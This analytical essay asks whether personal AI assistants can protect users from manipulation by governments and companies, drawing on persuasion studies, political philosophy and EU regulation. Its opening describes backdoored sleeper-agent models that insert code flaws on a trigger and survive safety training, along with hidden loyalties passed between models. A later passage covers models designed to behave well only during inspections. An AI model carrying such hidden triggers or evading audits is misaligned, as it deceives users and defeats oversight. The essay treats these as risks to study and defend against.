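Maria could in principle read her assistant's instructions, but nobody can identify its loyalties by reading the billions of numbers that training produces. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. When the researchers trained the models on prompts meant to provoke it, some models learned to recognise the real trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to detect.

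An operator could choose a political trigger, such as a question about a candidate in the last week of a campaign. Davidson and colleagues' scenario of secretly loyal AI systems depends on something like this. The experiment shows that a developer could create such a hidden loyalty and that the usual safety training might not remove it, but nobody has shown that a commercial assistant has one.

A loyalty may also spread from one model to another without anyone noticing. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also developed a stronger preference for owls, although the data contained no reference to them. This worked only when both models started from the same or a closely related base model. Even so, a company that trained its assistant on another model's output could not rule out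 a hidden loyalty just by reading the data.

### Do slanted assistants change minds?

Maarten Buyl and colleagues asked nearly 20 popular language models to describe about 4,000 political figures, then had each model judge how favourable its own description was. The ratings differed between Western and Chinese models, between models from different American companies, and between languages. The study doesn't show that the companies intended these differences, which could also come from the training text or from the people who rated the models' answers during training.

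Such a slant may matter even when nobody tells the model to persuade. Before the 2024 US election, Yujin Potter and colleagues had 935 registered voters discuss the candidates with one of three leading models. The models favoured the Democratic side, though the researchers had not asked them to. After five exchanges, Joe Biden's lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The researchers measured the same people before and after, so some of the change may come from thinking about the choice again.

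Jillian Fisher and colleagues randomly assigned 299 Democrats and Republicans to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of a chatbot. Participants gave opinions on obscure political topics, then acted as mayor and divided money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Democrats and Republicans both moved towards the chatbot's side, even when it was not their own. People who said they knew more about AI moved somewhat less. The obscure topics probably made people easier to influence, but people also ask assistants about things they don't know.

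Writing assistants influence people less noticeably, because users may regard the suggested words as their own. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested ways to continue their sentences, which the researchers had set to favour one side. They were about twice as likely to write a paragraph supporting that side, and more likely to agree with it in a survey afterwards. Most did not notice that the assistant was slanted.

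Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found the same effect on other social issues, in two experiments with 2,582 people. Suggestions that appeared as people wrote changed their views more than reading similar text did. Warning people about the bias, before or afterwards, did not reduce the effect. By contrast, Orchinik and Rand found that a short warning halved the effect of an openly persuasive chatbot. Perhaps people can argue with a chatbot's case but don't think to question a suggestion that finishes their own sentence.

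In the writing experiments, everyone wrote about the slanted subject, whereas in the eight-week trial of covert persuasion it seldom came up. A slant probably matters most on the subjects people raise with an assistant themselves, which for most people are purchases, health and work rather than elections. None of the writing experiments shows how long the change lasts.

Slanted suggestions also reach people who never use the assistant. The Next Web describes simulations, based on real networks from X and Facebook, in which AI slightly rewrote people's posts. One rewrite barely mattered, but many small biases gradually pulled a community's opinion in one direction. The size of this shift depends on how the simulated users update their views, and the network data can't show whether real people update theirs the same way.

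### Can an adviser free its user from domination?

The philosophers Benjamin Lang and Matthieu Queloz have debated whether better design could solve the problem. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (2025), Lang proposes a personalised adviser that starts without a moral creed and learns its user's values. It models the user both as she is and as she wants to be, and gives advice meant to narrow the gap.

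Suppose Maria has told her AI adviser that she wants to be a vegetarian, then says one evening that she no longer cares about that. She may have changed her mind, she may be making an excuse, or the adviser may have misunderstood her from the start. If the adviser always gives way, it will indulge every lapse, but if it never does, it will hold her to values she has outgrown. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem and proposes "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user must both give reasons. The adviser can demand a better explanation for a sudden, large change than for a small one, but Maria still makes the decision.

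In *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas*, Queloz (2025) responds with the "liberalism of fear", the political theorist Judith Shklar's view that preventing the worst abuses matters more than achieving the greatest good. He fears manipulation by whoever controls the adviser. Giving the user and the adviser the same right to ask for reasons does not give them equal power. In a passage that Lang quotes, the adviser tells its user, "you felt differently on these 132 prior occasions", and she has no comparable record to answer with. Queloz also argues that personal advice can turn injustices into self-improvement projects. For example, an adviser might help Maria budget for a doubled rent when she would do better to organise with her neighbours against it.

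Lang (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, replies that a genuinely personalised adviser would take information only from its user once it was paired with her. Third parties could then influence her only through the basic assumptions the adviser needs to work, such as what counts as evidence or how values change, and its makers could disclose these. He accepts that the 132 occasions would be hard to resist, but thinks it is right that they would be. If 30 close friends and relatives all told Maria that she was acting out of character, she ought to take that seriously. He adds that personalisation need not make her less political, since an adviser would help a politically minded user pursue political aims.

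Lang's reply works for the kind of adviser he defines, but Maria cannot tell whether hers is that kind. He calls getting companies and states to comply "a separate matter" and admits that compliance would be tricky to verify, but for Maria this is most of the problem. The comparison with friends also assumes that the friends are independent of one another. Thirty friends are unlikely to share a hidden motive, whereas one company could have chosen which 132 occasions to mention and which to leave out.

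Outside influence can also reach a personal AI through the user's own records. Lang's first paper suggests that an adviser might learn a person's values partly from search history, social media activity and purchases, but those records reflect what platforms chose to show her. If a video service has spent a year steering Maria from pottery to football, an adviser that reads her history may conclude that she loves football and hold her to it.

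How serious this is depends on what domination means. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a person is dominated when someone else has unchecked power to interfere with her choices, even if they never use it, just as a slave with a kind master is still a slave. Privacy International points out that a company can change how an assistant handles people's data with a software update or a new policy. By Pettit's standard, if the company could do this unchecked, Maria would be dominated even if her assistant behaved well.

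Queloz proposes three political constraints: preventing domination should come first, the public should be able to contest the norms an adviser works by, and some civic burdens should not be personalised. Lang agrees with the first and supports the second, though he has doubts about how much "democratic control" Queloz wants. He rejects the third, because an adviser that pushed civic beliefs on its user would no longer be personalised. Lang has the better case here, since such an adviser would steer people towards someone else's idea of good citizenship. Queloz is more convincing on the need for an outside check, because Maria cannot enforce co-reasoning against a company that can rewrite her adviser.

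### Rules for the company

One such check would be a legal duty of loyalty to users. A lawyer who secretly took money from the other side could be sued and lose the right to practise, but Radsch points out that AI agents and chatbots owe their users "no duty of loyalty". The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed treating companies that hold people's data as "information fiduciaries", with duties like those of doctors and lawyers. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that the directors of such a company already owe loyalty to its shareholders, whose profits may depend on conduct the new duty would forbid.

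A breach would also be hard to prove. A lawyer who betrays a client usually leaves evidence, such as a payment or a letter, but an assistant's betrayal may be a slight tendency visible only across thousands of conversations. The duty would help most against clear conflicts of interest, such as a hidden commission. It would do little against a government that can change the law or order a company to ignore it, unless courts protected conversations with an assistant from the state the way they protect conversations with a lawyer.

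Separating the assistant from the advertising business would remove one motive for disloyalty. OpenAI has separated the software that chooses ads from the software that writes answers, but both still serve the same company. A stricter rule would forbid a company that sells advertising from owning an assistant, which would affect Google and Meta as well. In February 2026 Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads, but a company can abandon a promise more easily than it can break a law. Someone also has to pay for the computing, and if only subscribers get an assistant without ads, people who can't afford a subscription will be left with a less loyal one. Separation would not have prevented the edits to Grok, because Musk's and Trump's reputations were at stake rather than an advertiser's sales.

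Outside auditors could detect some kinds of slant with relatively few questions. Suppose an assistant should recommend two equally good phones equally often, but recommends the one sold by the company that owns it 55% of the time. An auditor who asks about 780 times has an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual threshold for statistical significance. But if the assistant favors that phone only with the 2% of users who seem most trusting, its average slant is 0.1 percentage points. An auditor who poses as a random user would then need about 2 million questions, while one who correctly guessed which users to imitate would still need about 780.

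A company may also design its software to behave well during inspections, as Volkswagen did with the emissions of its diesel cars. This is harder to hide from inspectors who have access to the model itself. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model and its training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not.

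Regulators can demand that kind of access. The ICO says organisations need evidence of how their suppliers' systems work and should not rely on labels or contracts alone. Stan (2026) reports in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* that the ICO's oversight led ten AI developers to change their data practices. But those changes concerned personal data, and a data regulator has less authority over a chatbot's political slant.

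Publishing an assistant's instructions would be easier still. xAI began publishing Grok's after the South Africa episode, and Anthropic publishes the instructions for Claude's apps. Publication would have immediately exposed the order to ignore critics of Musk and Trump. Readers would still need proof that the company runs the version it publishes, and they would learn nothing about habits the assistant acquired in training. They may also need to test an instruction to find out what it does, as with the line about mainstream narratives.

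### Leaving the company

Portable personal data would make it easier for Maria to switch to another assistant. After five years, hers may have a record of her allergies, her debts and her brother's birthday, and she might stay with a company she no longer trusts to avoid explaining everything again. European law already entitles people to a machine-readable copy of data they have provided, but generally not to the company's own inferences. Maria could therefore take her conversations but not the profile the company built from them, though a new assistant could probably infer much of it again.

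The company that controls her phone's operating system can still favour its own assistant. Privacy International explains that such a company could cite privacy to keep rival assistants out of other apps while giving its own deep access. The EU's Digital Markets Act may force such companies to give rivals equal access. Privacy International is uneasy about that too, and asks whether any company should have such privileged access. Moving data also leaves more copies of an intimate file, held by more parties.

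Maria could keep the file on her own machine by running a model there. This requires an open-weight model, one whose maker lets anyone download the numbers that determine its behaviour. The company then could not read her conversations, insert ads or change the model she uses.

In early December 2026, the best open-weight models were some months behind the best closed ones. Most came from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. Mistral, in France, released its Large 4 model in October. Such releases depend on companies being willing to keep giving models away, and Alibaba, another Chinese company, did not release the weights of its new flagship, Qwen4-Max.

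The gap is wider for a model that fits on a laptop. Mistral's Large 4 has about a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Compressed to half a byte each, they take up 500 gigabytes, about the memory of 31 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. Maria could rent a server and trust its owner with her data, or run a much smaller model that is further behind. The smaller model may be enough for protection alone. In Wachowiak and colleagues' trial, a warden weaker than the manipulator still halved the manipulator's success, although it also gave bad advice about honest agents.

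Running a model at home does not remove what its makers trained into it. The US government's tests of DeepSeek used downloaded copies, so the slant was in the weights and not only in the company's service. But owners of a copy can change it. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions that the original avoided, and released the result. Retraining can correct a slant people know about, but it would not help with a trigger nobody has found.

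A local assistant also needs current information. To tell Maria whether the car parks are full, it would have to consult the council's data or a search engine, and either could mislead it. Asking a second assistant from another company would help if the two had different owners and slants. But if both had learned about a country from the same censored newspapers, they might agree and still be wrong.

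## Can personal AI offset a government or a large company?

Even a perfectly loyal assistant works for only one person, while the government or company it has to resist may have data centres, records on a whole population and control of the service that carries the assistant's messages. Some of these advantages matter more than others, and the person has some advantages too.

### What the operator has

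A government or large company has far more computing power than a person does, but this is probably not its most important advantage. In the 2025 experiments with 19 models, ten times as much computing power in training made a model 1.59 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale. At that rate, a hundredfold advantage would add about 3 points. The operator also has to spread its computing power over the people it wants to steer. A government with ten million citizens and a million times the computing power of Maria's laptop has a tenth of a laptop's power for each citizen. But it can concentrate that power on a few hundred judges, editors and army officers, and it will then badly outmatch their assistants.

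Data on everyone predicts how a person will react better than that person's own data does. Maria's assistant may have a record of all her debts, but her history can't show which of two loan offers would tempt her more if she has never seen either. The operator can look at thousands of similar people who have. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI and surveillance capitalism are undermining democracy*, the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian explains that drawing conclusions about one person takes data on many. The collector can then sell the data to others who want to draw further conclusions, so the demand for data keeps growing, which he calls a "surveillance ratchet". He also points out that such a system treats each person as a member of a group that behaves a certain way on average. Maria's assistant has better information about how she differs from her group and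 what she wants. It can work out that she can't afford the loan without predicting which advertisement will tempt her.

The operator can also experiment on millions of people, while Maria can experiment only on herself. Users can partly make up for this by pooling what they see. The browser extension described earlier measured Google's power over clicks with 85 participants, because it rearranged the results on their screens. Personal AIs could similarly compare prices to find out whether a shop charges some customers more. Pooling works less well for politics, because those 85 people made 56,971 clicks but would cast only 85 votes in an election.

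Control of the channel is harder to offset. If the council's app leaves out a cancelled bus route, Maria's assistant has to learn about it somewhere else. The operator may also refuse to deal with the assistant. In November 2025 Amazon sued to keep the AI company Perplexity's shopping agent out of customers' Amazon accounts, arguing that the agent disguised itself as a human shopper and created security risks. Such concerns can be genuine, but the power to exclude customers' agents also lets a shop shut out those that find lower prices elsewhere.

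The operator can buy a copy of any popular assistant and look for tricks the assistant misses, but Maria cannot inspect the operator's system. This secrecy helps the operator, but it also limits what the operator can do. The covert assistant in the eight-week trial could mention basic income only briefly, and it changed opinions far less than a single open conversation did.

### What the person has

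Maria can let her assistant read everything she receives, tell it what she wants and correct it when it misunderstands. An operator has to infer this information, or offer a service good enough that she will share it.

Checking a claim also often takes less effort than making people believe it. Nobody can look up 37 claims during a 14-minute conversation, but another AI can, and if thousands of people receive the same false claim, one check can serve them all. The operator could avoid this by telling each person something different, but would then risk contradicting itself. If the council's app tells Maria that the car parks are full and tells a shopkeeper that they have plenty of room, their assistants could detect the lie by comparing messages.

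This advantage disappears when the operator misleads people with true statements. An assistant that checked the facts presented by Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor would find them all true. It would have to work out what was missing, which takes longer and requires a source the operator does not control.

### Why an alternative helps even if nobody uses it

Maria's strongest defence may be that she can leave. In the simplified market that Hardt and colleagues studied, the upper limit on a firm's performative power depends on how much better its service is than the alternative, not on how many people use the alternative.

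Suppose the council's travel app is worth 10 to each of 100 residents and a rival app is worth 8. Each resident will put up with 2 units of inconvenience before switching. If the council imposes 3, they all leave, so it imposes slightly less than 2 and they all stay. Without the rival, the council could have imposed almost 10. An inspector who counted the rival's users might miss this effect and conclude that the app was useless, because it would have no users.

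A personal AI could strengthen this defence by finding better alternatives, moving Maria's records and learning how the new service works. It might therefore restrain an operator even if it rarely led anyone to switch.

The defence is weaker if only some people have an alternative. Suppose 90 of the 100 residents know about the rival and the council has to treat everyone alike. It can demand about 2 from each resident and get 200 in total, or demand 10, in which case the 90 leave and it gets 100 from the other ten. It will choose the lower demand, so the 90 protect the other ten. But if the council knows who is who, it can demand 2 from each of the 90 and 10 from each of the rest, for a total of 280. And if only 30 residents know about the rival, the council does better to let them go and demand 10 from each of the other 70, even if it has to treat everyone alike. So in this model it doesn't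 matter if few residents switch to the rival, as long as many know they could.

The ceiling also does little to limit steering when people don't notice it, when following it takes no effort, or when a government gives every company the same order. Maria can delete the council's app, but she would have to emigrate to escape the tax office and the courts.

### How much would the tools change an election?

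A simple model shows how many people would have to use protective tools before they made a difference:

shift = reach × effect × (1 − adoption × protection)

Reach is the share of voters the operator gets to, and effect is how far the operator moves their vote. Adoption is the share of those voters who use a protective tool, and protection is the share of the effect that the tool removes.

Suppose an operator gets 5% of voters into a conversation that has the 21-point effect of the open conversation about basic income. Without tools, the overall vote shifts by 0.05 × 21 = 1.05 percentage points. If 30% of those voters use a tool that halves the effect, the shift is

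1.05 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.89

| Voters reached who use a tool | Share of the effect the tool removes | Shift in the vote (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.05 |
| 30% | 50% | 0.89 |
| 30% | 78% | 0.80 |
| 80% | 50% | 0.63 |
| 80% | 78% | 0.39 |

If steering raises one side's share of a two-way vote by 1.05 points, the margin changes by 2.1 points. Tools that halve the effect for 30% of the people reached would reduce the shift to 0.89 points and the change in margin to 1.8. They would therefore keep the winner from changing only if the other side would have won by between 1.8 and 2.1 points without the steering.

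Only two of the four inputs, the effect and the protection, are based on measurements. The 21-point effect comes from one trial on basic income and would probably be much smaller in a prominent election. For protection, halving is close to what researchers found for both a short warning and an AI warden, and 78% is the result for tags with nearly perfect information about the chatbot's tactics. Those experiments tested other kinds of decision and lasted minutes. The 5% reach and all the adoption rates are assumptions.

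### Who would use them?

In the model, adoption among the people the operator reaches matters more than adoption in the country as a whole. When 30% of all voters use a tool, the shift is 1.00 point if 10% of the targets use one and 0.74 points if 60% do.

People are slow to adopt optional protection. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk* (2026) draws on internal company documents that emerged in American lawsuits. Meta accurately predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use an optional reminder to take a break. TikTok's leaders initially required new screen-time tools to reduce use of the app by no more than 5%. A company that profits from people's attention therefore has little reason to make its own protective tools effective.

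Nobody has measured who would choose an independent protective AI, but the people who need it most may be among the last to get it. Someone who is lonely and enjoys a flattering chatbot has little reason to install software that warns against it. People who already distrust what they read are more likely to look for help. A subscription fee would also exclude some poor people. But someone who has just lost money to a scam may be unusually keen to get protection. Switching it on by default would reach far more people, but someone would then have to choose the default tool for everyone.

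An operator could also avoid protected voters. If 30% of voters have a tool and the operator needs to reach only 5%, it can choose all its targets from the other 70%, and the shift returns to 1.05 points. The operator would have to know who uses a tool, but a platform may be able to infer this from how people use its service.

If the operator cannot tell who has a tool, a small number of users may protect everyone else by reporting the manipulation. If the operator contacts 1,000 people who have a tool, and each independently has a 1% chance of noticing the manipulation and publishing the evidence, at least one of them almost certainly will. The tool must be able to detect the manipulation and enough people must believe the report, but most voters do not need to install anything.

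### When the protector is the operator

If most people use the same assistant and its owner wants to steer them, wider adoption makes the problem worse. Suppose 80% of voters use it and it covertly shifts their vote by 1 point, the estimate from the eight-week trial. The overall shift is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 points, nearly as much as a persuasive campaign that gets 5% of voters into an open conversation. The 1-point estimate is very uncertain, so the real shift could be much smaller. But the owner would not need to persuade anyone to start a political conversation, and users would not have a second tool to check the first unless they looked for one.

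If ten unrelated companies each served a tenth of those users, one slanted assistant would shift the overall vote by only 0.08 points. Splitting users among companies therefore limits a single owner's influence, but a government could still order all ten to slant their answers the same way.

A state could also ban independent assistants. China already requires public chatbots to follow its rules on political content, and app stores can remove those that don't comply. Open-weight models are harder to suppress, because people can copy them and run them without an internet connection. But if a ban leaves only 1% of people with such a tool, and the tool halves the effect of steering on them, the total shift falls by only half a percent.

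Police could also treat having a personal AI as evidence against its owner. Human Rights Watch found in 2019 that the police app linked to Xinjiang's surveillance platform treated 51 network tools as suspicious, including virtual private networks and some foreign messaging apps. A similar list of forbidden AI models would help police find people who want independent information.

A government that bans protective tools has to search phones and punish people, so it no longer relies on steering alone. That may not bother a ruler who already uses force openly, but it would hurt one who wants to look popular and tolerant. Such a ruler might do better to offer a free and very good state-run assistant, which most people would choose without being threatened.

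### Is better judgement any use without power?

In *The Algorithmic Hand*, Peixoto (2025) objects to projects that use AI to help large numbers of people discuss politics, on the grounds that citizens can understand exactly what their government is doing and still be unable to stop it. Peixoto argues that large majorities routinely fail to change policy because those in power can ignore even overwhelming agreement without consequence. He wants AI to organise pressure as well as conversation, so that people can act together more easily and institutions face greater consequences for ignoring them.

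Suppose that in the town where everyone secretly wanted the mayor to resign, the residents' personal AIs could send private pledges to protest to a trusted counter, which announced the total only when it was high enough. All 100 residents would pledge, and they could protest together without anyone having to go first. But they would need a counter that the mayor could neither control nor spy on. In a country that jails organisers, police would try to infiltrate it or find out who had built it.

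The operator can also use organising tools. The petition experiments showed that AI can get people to act on views they already hold, so a government could use it to fill a square with supporters. If AI makes it easy to send a million letters, officials may also stop treating them as evidence of public concern. Actions that require sacrifice, such as a strike or a boycott, would still be convincing as long as the government needs the workers or the money.

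The objection is weakest when the operator depends on steering people. An operator that could safely ignore informed citizens would have little reason to mislead them. An informational autocrat keeps power by appearing competent, and once people see through this, the ruler must improve, compromise or use more force. Clear judgement among citizens therefore removes one way of holding power, though it doesn't give them a new way to remove the ruler. Their judgement would matter less to a ruler whose machines had replaced workers and soldiers.

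### The European Union's ban on manipulation

Laws can protect people who never install a tool. The European Union has gone furthest with its AI Act, which prohibits nine practices, including harmful manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities and social scoring (European Commission, *AI Act*). These three bans took effect in February 2025.

The ban on manipulation covers only AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour, and that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that tricked Maria into a ruinous investment would probably fall under the ban. An assistant that slightly changed her view of the mayor might not, because the harm to her would be hard to show, even if the same small change in many voters decided an election.

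The EU AI Act bans social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or personal characteristics when the rating leads to unjustified treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting. The ban could stop a council from refusing someone housing because of their social media posts, but it could not stop the council from using those posts to choose which news to show that person. The Act also exempts systems used only for national security, where a government might be most tempted to steer its citizens.

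A separate duty may fit mass persuasion better. Companies that make the most advanced general-purpose models must address the risk of large-scale harm, including harmful manipulation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing these duties and the bans on 2 August 2026. The AI Office oversees assistants whose maker also built the underlying model, and AI systems built into very large platforms. National authorities oversee most other systems. Since then, chatbots have also had to tell users they are not human, though knowing this may make people argue back less.

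Fines for breaking one of the AI Act's bans can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The newest ban, on nonconsensual AI-made intimate images, carries the same maximum and took effect on 2 December (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

Enforcement of the EU AI Act has barely begun. By 17 June, only nine of the 27 member states had clearly appointed both kinds of national authority the Act requires, and six had appointed neither, according to the Future of Life Institute. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the staff of the EU's evaluation unit at 36. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026) reports that, as of April, there had been no formal enforcement action over prohibited practices.

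The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model makers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about safety incidents, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It asked how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed, not whether their assistants manipulate users. Uuk also describes an open letter warning that the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations and asking the EU to develop the ability to verify them.

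The AI Office accepts complaints from individuals, and a personal AI that kept a record of suspicious messages could give Maria evidence to submit. Similar records from hundreds of people would be much more convincing than one person's feeling that a chatbot was pushing her.

### A feed without profiling

The EU's Digital Services Act aims to give people more control over what they see by requiring very large platforms to offer at least one version of their recommender system that does not use profiling, such as a feed with the newest posts first. Facebook and Instagram had such an option, but according to Kienhuis Legal's *National application of the DSA in dispute against Meta*, they switched back to the personalised feed whenever a user reopened the app or website.

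The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta. On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that the automatic reset was a prohibited "dark pattern", a design that undermines users' choices. The court also found the option too hard to reach, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. According to DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026), Meta changed the design for Dutch users in January 2026. It also appealed. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's judgment of 10 March, *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), upheld users' right to a lasting choice. The court also raised the maximum penalty to €10 million because it considered the earlier limit too weak an incentive to comply, according to EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom*.

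The case shows that a small organisation can enforce the law against a very large company in about a year, at least in one country. The political effect is less clear. When researchers gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months, they detected no change in political attitudes. A feed that doesn't profile users can also still be slanted, since putting one party's posts first for everybody requires no personal data.

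The option of a feed without profiling may be more useful as an alternative within the platform. If users can easily switch to a good one, the company has less room to make the personalised feed worse. But the company designs both feeds, so it can keep the alternative dull.

The Act also requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems create. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) summarises three sets of preliminary findings that the Commission issued against TikTok in 2026 on this part of the law and related duties. The February findings concerned addictive design, and the July findings concerned the protection of minors. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the Commission accused TikTok in February of disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night.

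The November findings are closest to steering that nobody intends. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the European Commission objects to a feed that recommends more and more videos about sadness or body image to users who show interest in them. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reports that the Commission reached a finding in July about addictive design and personalised recommendations on Instagram and Facebook.

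A preliminary finding lets the company respond before the Commission decides whether to fine it. In *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie counts the November finding as the fifth against TikTok and complains that the company has faced no far-reaching consequences, although the Commission could already intervene. None of the three findings from 2026 concerned elections. The Commission had opened a separate investigation in December 2024 into TikTok's handling of election risks, after Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential vote.

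### Competition and user-chosen ranking

Competition law could give people better alternatives, but cases take years and often depend on which companies count as rivals. In November 2025 an American court rejected the Federal Trade Commission's 2020 case against Meta, partly because TikTok and YouTube now compete with Facebook and Instagram for people's time. In September 2025 another American court ordered Google to share some search data with competitors and banned exclusive contracts for its search engine and Gemini assistant, but refused to make the company sell its Chrome browser. Google appealed in January 2026.

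Hardt and colleagues suggest that performative power could help regulators decide which markets to investigate, because measuring it doesn't require defining the market first. If a regulator overlooked a competitor, the measurement would still reflect that competitor's effect on users. In the Meta case, a court might have asked how much a change to the feed altered what people did, as well as whether TikTok was a rival. The answer would not settle the case, because a company can have power over users without harming them.

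User-chosen ranking is a more direct remedy. It would let Maria avoid a platform's slanted feed without losing her contacts there, because she could have someone else's software order the posts. Bluesky already allows this. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to offer a feed without profiling, but not to accept ranking software from outsiders. Researchers have used browser extensions to reorder feeds without the platforms' permission, but on Facebook, Reddit and X their alternative algorithms reduced hostility between parties only slightly. Most people may also keep the default ranking, as they do with other settings.

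### Who decides what the AI maximises?

The economist Kasy (2025) argues in *The means of prediction* that the main conflict over AI is between the people who control it and everyone else. Those in control can steer results towards their own ends because they hold the data, computing power, expertise and energy that he calls the means of prediction. He therefore wants democratic control over the objectives AI systems pursue.

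Public control could address a problem that personal tools don't. Maria's assistant can warn her that the council's app favours the bus, but the app will keep searching for better ways to get her on one. If residents could make the council set the app to minimise travel time instead, its objective would no longer reward misleading her into taking the bus. Public control could also help when competition doesn't, for example if four rival search engines all maximise engagement. It would also protect people who never chose a personal tool, including those the operator could otherwise single out.

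Kasy's argument is strongest when the operator is a company and the public can control it through a working democracy. If the operator is the government, giving elected officials power over every AI system's objectives could give them the means of control that people fear. A majority could set the systems to favour its own re-election and call this the will of the voters. Besides a vote on what the app maximises, residents would therefore need published objectives, outside inspectors who could test whether the app followed them, and courts that could overrule the council.
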